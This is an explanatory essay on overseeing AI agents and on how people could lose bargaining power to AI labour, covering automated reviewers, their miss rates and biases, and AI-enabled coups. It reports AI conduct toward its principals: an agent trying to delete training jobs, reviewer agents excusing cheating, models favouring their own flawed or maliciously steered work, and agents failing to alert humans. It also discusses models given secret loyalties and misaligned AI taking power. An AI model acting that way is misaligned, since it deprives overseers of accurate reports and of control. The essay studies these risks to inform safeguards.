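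The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also announcing a product that replaces most of these requests, so the result suited it. Neither point explains why the refusal rate fell so much during long sessions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans are surely a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that people's attention is more useful when agents ask for it rarely.

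### Handing the review to AI

Auto mode, the product Anthropic was announcing, blocks risky actions with an automated check and lets the rest go ahead. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the comparison with the testers, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and this rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

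In the experiment, a person would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of them (about 5%). They would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to refuse these commands as any others, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder than average for people to spot too.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The same miss rate becomes more serious as the number of agents grows. If each of 33 million agents attempted one dangerous action a week, a check that missed 11% would let through about 3.6 million dangerous actions a week.

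AI companies also rely on automated review for their own agents. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for its employees' work in Claude Code. In one long session there, Claude tried to delete jobs that were using hundreds of chips to train models, and the automated check flagged the commands before they ran. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the company's internal monitoring: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human response comes after all four. This arrangement can handle very many agents per person, but people then depend on the automated layers to flag what needs their attention.

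### Reviewers that resemble the workers

An AI reviewer is most useful when it notices what the worker got wrong, which is less likely if the two make the same mistakes. One way to measure how similar their mistakes are is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on a question when both get it right or both get it wrong. If a worker and a reviewer are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, which is the agreement above chance (0.09) divided by the most there could be (0.18). The reviewer is then wrong on 55% of the questions the worker gets wrong, instead of 10%, so it misses more of the worker's mistakes than it catches even though its overall accuracy is still 90%.

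Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement. They then had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to thousands of difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

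A judge can have this bias without anything like loyalty, because if it relies on its own knowledge, it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which fits Kim and colleagues' results. All these models are much weaker than today's, so the size of the bias may have changed.

Recent tests add to the mixed evidence on whether AI judges favour their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the biases were small. Compared with other judges, Gemma favoured its own family by 3.8% and Llama by 2.6%, while Qwen marked its own family down by 2.8%. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which the judge had the same weights as the model that wrote the text. It gained no more from reading the text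 than a judge from another family did, and the researchers concluded that it did not favour its own model's writing.

How developers set up the review may matter more than whether the reviewer shares the worker's weights. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code it was rating made little difference.

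The effect was strongest when the model really had just produced the work, and it was larger for bad work than for good. In a fresh conversation, a model rated a working piece of code above a faulty one about 99% of the time. When the model wrote and rated the code in the same response, the figure fell to 89%. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed malicious instructions. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test a reviewer only on other models' work could overestimate how well it will check its own.

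A developer can easily avoid much of this bias by starting a new copy for each review. But this gives the new copy no knowledge that the worker lacked, so adding more reviewer copies does little to catch the mistakes that all the copies make.

### Counting trusted reviewers

The shortage of human attention matters less if AI reviewers grow in number along with the agents they watch. A company that runs one reviewer for every ten agents needs 3.3 million reviewers for 33 million agents and 33 million for 330 million, so review takes the same share of compute at either scale. If the reviewers refer 0.5% of agent-hours to humans as suspicious, a million people overseeing 33 million agents have almost an hour and a half to look into each flagged hour. Humans can also test a reviewer model once and then run many copies of it, so the work of establishing that it is trustworthy doesn't grow in proportion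 to the number of copies.

On this view, the ratio that matters is that of trusted reviewers to agents, which could stay constant even if the number of agents per person rose a thousandfold. But not every AI reviewer should be counted as trusted.

 

If reviewers and workers share weights, and those weights are misaligned, the number of trustworthy reviewers falls from 3.3 million to zero just as all 33 million agents become a threat. The reviewers might still report the workers, but people couldn't rely on them to do so. None of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human.

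Reviewers from another developer would make such a failure less likely, but there are few to choose from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company whose agents use one of these model families therefore has two main alternatives for its reviewers, and it may not want to show a competitor's model everything its agents do. Outsiders also have little information for judging how far to trust these products. The index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

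People may remain useful even when they understand the work much less well than the AI reviewers do. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of best guesses about the field as of April, describes agents that repeatedly inspect one another's work. They often fix cheating, but sometimes they all maintain that a cheat is acceptable, even though they know at some level that nobody intended it. Adding a person with very little context can help substantially. A million full-time reviewers could give each of 33 million agents about 73 minutes of such review a week, or each of 171 million agents about 14 minutes.

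## How people lose bargaining power when AI labour outgrows human labour

Even if overseers stopped every agent that misbehaved, people could still lose control of their future if well-behaved agents took over their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that markets and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Workers can win a strike because their employer needs them. They also spend their wages, and consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, so companies compete to make what people want.

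Governments depend on people too. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work gains from educating them and keeping them productive. It also needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or use their discretion in applying it. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal. If AI systems did all this work, people might keep their votes and their right to protest, but a government would lose much less by ignoring them.

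Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. A government that hardly needs to tax its people can be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would be in a similar position, and would also need fewer people for its army and ministries.

People might stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, while directing a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy looks prosperous.

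### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

People can lose bargaining power even if every agent obeys its instructions. Suppose a finance ministry replaces 1,000 tax inspectors with agents that do exactly what the minister tells them. The ministry then has 1,000 fewer people who might resign, strike or talk to a journalist if the minister ordered them to go after political opponents. Such replacements can spread without anyone planning it, because organizations that keep slower, more expensive human workers fall behind rivals that replace them with agents.

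The argument needs fewer assumptions to show that most people would lose influence than to show that humanity as a whole would. If every AI agent faithfully served its owner, a few thousand owners might end up running the world. That would be dreadful for everyone else, but humans would still be deciding the future. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too, because AI labour would be too fast and complex for them to oversee, and owners who insisted on overseeing it would fall behind. But even without oversight, something would have to steer the AI systems away from what their owners wanted. Misaligned AI could do that, and so could competition that pushed all the owners toward results none of them liked, as in an arms race.

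Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which something like misalignment determines the result. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines. "Mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and nobody can perfectly tell the two apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread, without attacking anyone, until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. This depends on people being unable to identify the mutants, but in practice people might be able to once the mutants were using a large share of the world's electricity.

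### How the ratio affects people's share of pay

Let H be the amount of human labour and A the amount of AI labour, both in human-equivalent workers. Labour income here means everything employers pay for work, whether people or AI systems do it. (The AI part goes to whoever owns the models and chips.) If people and AI are perfect substitutes, so that one can replace the other in any job at a fixed rate, then

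human share of labour income = H / (H + A)

Under the formula, people earn half of labour income when there is one AI worker per person and 9% when there are ten. The 100 million frontier agents considered earlier do the work of 2.6 million to 420 million people, which would leave the world's 3.6 billion workers with between 99.9% and 90% of labour income.

People's share of labour income can fall without their pay falling. If ten AI workers joined each human worker and all of them earned the old wage, total labour income would rise elevenfold and people's share would fall to one eleventh, which would be relative disempowerment. People's pay would fall if they and AI systems all needed something in fixed supply, such as land.

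People and AI can also be complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, employers increase the amount of AI labour they use per hour of human labour by about σ per cent. With equal weights, meaning that the two sides earn the same at parity,

human share of labour income = 1 / (1 + (A/H)^((σ − 1)/σ))

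When σ is very large, this is the same as the first formula. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and at ten AI workers per person the human share is 1 / (1 + 1/10), or 91%. The human share is this high because AI labour has become so plentiful that its price has fallen further than its use has risen. For example, if every lawsuit needs both research and a human advocate in court, and research becomes almost free, most of what clients pay will go to the advocate.

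At ten to one, then, people could earn either 9% or 91% of labour income. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether some tasks are still done only by people. Suppose the economy has many equally important tasks, with σ = 0.5 between them. AI can do some of the tasks, people can do all of them, and everyone moves to whichever task pays best. The table gives people's share of labour income.

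| Share of tasks AI can do | 1 AI worker per person | 10 per person | 100 per person | 1,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 50% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 90% | 50% | 11% | 55% | 93% |
| 100% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

If a tenth of tasks still require humans, going from 10 to 1,000 AI workers per person raises people's share from 11% to 93%, because the human tasks become the bottleneck. If no tasks require humans, the same increase cuts their share from 9% to 0.1%. A growing AI population can therefore strengthen people's position for years, then ruin it once AI can do the remaining tasks. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages similarly rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people's bargaining power was safe.

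The table also assumes that people who lose one kind of work can take up another. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, covers both this case and the opposite extreme, in which displaced workers leave the labour force for good. In the table's example with 90% of tasks automated and ten AI workers per person, the human share would rise from 11% to 55% if displaced workers did not return, but all of that share would go to the tenth of people whose jobs remained.

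Humans may keep doing some tasks because AI can't do them, and others because people want a human. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, mentions therapists and judges among the workers whose jobs are probably safe for now. People could keep choosing human therapists for as long as they have the money to pay them, but a legislature could change a rule that judges must be human.

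### Seizing power with fewer people

A would-be dictator has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could have refused to shoot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI workers could replace these people, so that a small group could seize power. Davidson discusses the idea in the AXRP interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which starts with how people stage coups without AI.

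A head of government could staff the army and ministries with AI systems loyal only to that leader. An AI company's staff could give a model a secret loyalty before others deploy it. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking and planning. In all these cases the danger comes from AI that obeys the wrong person. But a reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that an attempt would probably also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control them.

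How many posts would AI have to fill? Suppose a coup succeeds if a share q of the relevant posts obey, AI systems always obey, and a share c of the people would obey. Then

AI share of posts needed = (q − c) / (1 − c)

| Share of people who would obey | AI share needed if half of all posts must obey | AI share needed if 80% must obey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 78% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 60% | none | 50% |

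AI therefore doesn't have to replace everyone for people to lose bargaining power. The true figures may be lower than these. People are more willing to refuse when they expect their colleagues to refuse too, so each post that goes to an AI could make the remaining people more obedient.

Posts also differ in importance, because some let the people in them block an order. If an order has to pass through ten people, and each has an 80% chance of carrying it out, it gets through 11% of the time. If AI that always complies fills five of those posts, the order gets through 33% of the time. If AI fills eight of the ten, the order gets through 64% of the time, so the two remaining people still have a 36% chance of stopping it.

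The number of AI systems relative to the whole population matters little here, because even a large state's security forces are a small part of the world's workforce. Even in the low case worked out earlier, 100 million frontier agents would do less than 0.1% as much work as the world's labour force, but more than the roughly two million people in the US armed forces. Agents can't patrol a street without robots, so soldiers will be harder to replace than the analysts who read intercepted messages. But in some countries, people could lose the protection of being needed by their government long before AI labour matches human labour.

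### Jobs and pay in 2026

American workers' share of income in businesses outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government began counting in 1947, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

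Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) includes a chart showing the business measure at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the latest fall largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to ordinary automation, tighter cost control and capital spending. But he thinks the share could fall below 50% if the gains keep going to owners of capital and a small number of firms.

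Even a large effect from AI would be hard to see in these statistics, because income from AI looks like any other return on capital. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.

The employment evidence is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records through September 2025 and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks to their employers. Employment of more experienced workers held steady. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it.

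*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations weren't leaving or losing jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring. Slow hiring can weaken bargaining power even if nobody loses a job, because workers who would struggle to find another job are less able to demand a raise.

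Other researchers found no such effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June to August 2026, when they thought AI might first be used widely enough at work to matter. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They found some evidence that recent graduates' unemployment was higher in occupations where people can work remotely, which are the jobs an agent without a body could most easily take. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

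*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI is replacing people's work. It reports a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults, in which 20% said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1%. But AI usually did only part of a task. It did all or nearly all of the work for 10% of people who designed computer systems or software, and for fewer than 7% of those doing any other task in the survey. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

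Handing a task to AI isn't the same as eliminating a job, and the survey asked about AI in general, not agents. The employment studies also look at AI in general. They compare occupations by their exposure to it and don't count agents. Agents may have weakened some workers' bargaining position in 2026, most plausibly among young people looking for office jobs, but nobody has shown that agents caused any measurable part of the fall in labour's share of income.

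### Votes, property and slow adoption

People can have power without working. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own homes and shares, and receive a large part of public spending in most rich countries. AI systems can't vote or own property, so being numerous gives them no legal claim on anything. A state whose income doesn't come from its people's work needn't turn against them. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

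These are good examples, but the state in each still depends on people. Retired voters have working children, and the officials who pay their pensions expect to retire one day. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. Neither side has a precedent, because no country has tried running without most of its people's work.

Property may also protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's wealth grows 5% a year while the economy grows 30%, after ten years the family will be 63% richer, but its share of the economy will have fallen to 12% of what it was. A family that owned a slice of every company would keep up, but most families don't.

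Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, people who had lost their economic influence would depend on the state to treat them well, just when the state stopped depending on them. The state would also gain new power over them, since it could threaten to stop the payments.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy more slowly than many forecasts assume. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning it could transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes how factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. It took 40 years to develop factories laid out around electric power, with new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan thinks AI will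 need a similar reorganization, which has hardly begun even in software.

Narayanan also argues that agents aren't reliable enough to replace people in high-stakes work. In his team's tests of models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He and Kapoor looked into layoffs that companies blamed on AI and found that every company was under financial pressure. Coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and AI isn't shrinking the rest, such as working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. He expects knowledge workers to become more like crane operators, who leave the heavy lifting to a machine but stay in control of it.

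If Narayanan is right, the economy will stay in the upper rows of the table for a long time, and humans will still do many tasks. But a crane operator's bargaining power doesn't help the labourers the crane replaced. They depend on demand growing enough to create other jobs, as he says happened with bank tellers after cash machines arrived. New companies can also organize around AI from the start, and Tawil notes that competition from them could speed up layoffs elsewhere. Narayanan says his framework applies unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

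Slow adoption would also give people time to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, says they all assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Voters might well interrupt that progress if millions of them lost their jobs while they still had some influence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies growing rich from AI will use their money to sway governments and public opinion, and that a country that holds back may fall behind others. Resistance would still be possible, but both pressures would probably grow the longer people waited.

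### Sharing ownership and keeping people in decisive posts

Owning capital could replace some of the influence people now get from working. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Trammell and Anson Ho for Epoch AI, classifies the main proposals for sharing wealth after AI can do people's work. One important difference is who would control the capital. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, but the residents don't own shares in the fund. The governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away and could come with votes on how companies behave. But people who needed money might sell them, so a lasting scheme would probably have to restrict sales.

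Keeping people's share of income from falling would take a great deal of capital. Suppose labour income, including what AI labour earns, stays at 60% of national income, and people's share of that falls to 9%. Their wages would then be about 5% of national income. To get back to 60% of national income, they would need about 58% of all other income. Preserving their standard of living could take much less, because the economy might have grown many times over. But people would then have much less say in what the economy was used for.

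Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important sectors. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries that adopt it could lose out to countries that don't.

That problem is much smaller if the rule covers only a few decisive posts. Keeping people in two of the ten posts in the earlier example would cost almost nothing compared with keeping human workers throughout an economy. But those people would have to understand what they were approving and be free to refuse it. In Anthropic's coding study, fewer than one in seven testers refused a clearly dangerous command, and officers who were no more careful than the testers would offer little protection.

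AI systems could also refuse to help with coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to do this, and to let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. This would preserve some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide, but it would also make AI less obedient to governments, which may not welcome it. Human soldiers decide more or less separately, so a plotter has to win over thousands of them, whereas copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey. A plotter who found a way to retrain the model could remove every refusal at once.
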